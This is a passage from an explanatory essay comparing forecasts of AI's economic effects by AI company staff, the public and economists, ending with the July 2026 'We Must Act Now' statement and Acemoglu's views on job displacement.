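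The survey covers staff at only one company, and people who expect little from AI are unlikely to join it. Anthropic also benefits if customers and investors believe that its products will soon do most office work. Its employees have money at stake too. *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) describes many people at OpenAI and Anthropic as "soon-to-be billionaires and decamillionaires". The staff may still be right, and they have probably used more capable systems than most of the public has. But their answers are evidence of what people at one leading company believe, and don't represent AI researchers in general.

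AI company staff and the public also report different experiences with AI today. Among people who use AI at work, 59 per cent of the staff said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26 per cent of the public. These are impressions, which can be wrong. Programmers in METR's first trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

Sacher and colleagues also found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong among AI company staff and the public. This supports Cunningham, because the two groups seem to reason alike about jobs but disagree about what AI will be able to do. The finding is compatible with Karger's result if economists, who have studied how technologies spread, disagree about the economy in ways that other people do not.

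Anthropic then fed each person's answers into its own economic model, so the results are not the respondents' own growth forecasts. According to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, the median result for US growth in 2030 was 5.4 per cent for the public and 17.1 per cent for the staff. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly, the median answer was 2.4 per cent a year up to 2030, and 3.5 per cent if AI progress was rapid. Part of the difference may come from timing, but most of it probably comes from the model, in which saved time turns into output more readily than people expect in the economy.

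### Expecting capable AI and modest growth

Expecting AI to be able to do most work by 2030 is consistent with expecting growth of about 3 per cent, because firms may not use it for most work by then. The economists in Karger's survey expected generative AI to assist with 10 per cent of US work hours in 2030, and with 24 per cent even if progress is rapid. If each assisted hour produced 30 per cent more, which is the saving the OECD team assumes, assistance with 24 per cent of hours would raise output by about 7 per cent. Over five years, that would add less than 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, close to the difference the economists expected between slow and rapid progress.

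The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that adoption would be slow and uneven, as it was with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned shortages of power, chips and data centres, and problems largely unrelated to AI, such as an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars. If AI added a percentage point to growth and a shrinking workforce took one away, total growth would not change despite AI's large effect.

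A median forecast can also fail to show that a forecaster thinks something extreme might happen. In an invented example, someone who sees an 85 per cent chance of 2 per cent growth and a 15 per cent chance of 10 per cent growth has a median forecast of 2 per cent, and even their average is only 3.2 per cent. Cunningham found that forecasters on Metaculus expected rapid progress in AI but little change in the economy, and suggests this kind of uncertainty as one explanation.

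The position is weaker for 2050. In the rapid scenario, machines could do most mental and physical work as cheaply as people by 2030, and firms would then have twenty years to adopt them. Factory owners had to work out how to use electricity, but machines that were better than people at most tasks could do much of the work of redesigning firms to use them. For growth to stay at 3.5 per cent, obstacles that intelligence can't remove would have to hold back much of the economy for two decades. The need for permission to treat patients is one such obstacle, but most office work requires no permit. Karger and colleagues suspect the survey may have encouraged caution by displaying past growth figures prominently beside the questions.

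Cunningham (2026) worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would follow if computers could do everything people do. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham now thinks that this might happen, and that "things would go bananas" if it did. Assuming that computers can do everything is stronger than Karger's rapid scenario, which covers most tasks. The difference matters because a few tasks that only people can do may be enough to limit growth.

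Several kinds of evidence could show before 2050 that the modest forecast is wrong. AI might assist with far more than a quarter of work hours by 2030, or productivity might start rising quickly in construction and healthcare, where its growth has long been slow. Cunningham suggests watching for faster improvement in quantities that have improved steadily for decades, such as crop yields and the number of transistors on a chip. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that real interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI. Rates had not risen by October 2025, but this shows only that investors did not expect transformative AI, and they could be wrong.

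### The statement of July 2026

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a warning called "We Must Act Now". Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). The signatories include the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic (Fortune, 2026).

In the four-sentence text, the signatories write that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and warn that this could transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". They list both large-scale job displacement and major gains in living standards as possible results. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI, and to build "incentives, guardrails,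 and institutions" that steer it towards complementing people and benefiting society.

In the statement, many leading economists treat an industrial revolution, the most demanding of the usual standards for "transformative", as a real possibility. But the statement gives no probabilities, and its main claims are qualified with "may" and "could". An economist who gives rapid progress a 14 per cent chance and forecasts growth of 2.5 per cent could consistently sign it, since a one-in-seven chance of upheaval is a good reason to prepare. KSAT's *Hundreds of economists say we must act now on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who also signed, went further in a separate comment, calling it "highly plausible that AI will drastically transform our economies".

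Daron Acemoglu signed too, although he had estimated that AI would add only 0.7 per cent to productivity over ten years. He told Guggenheim that AI was likely to displace 10 per cent of jobs within the next decade. Both forecasts can be right. If a company replaces its call-centre staff with only slightly cheaper software, the workers lose their jobs and the economy gains very little.
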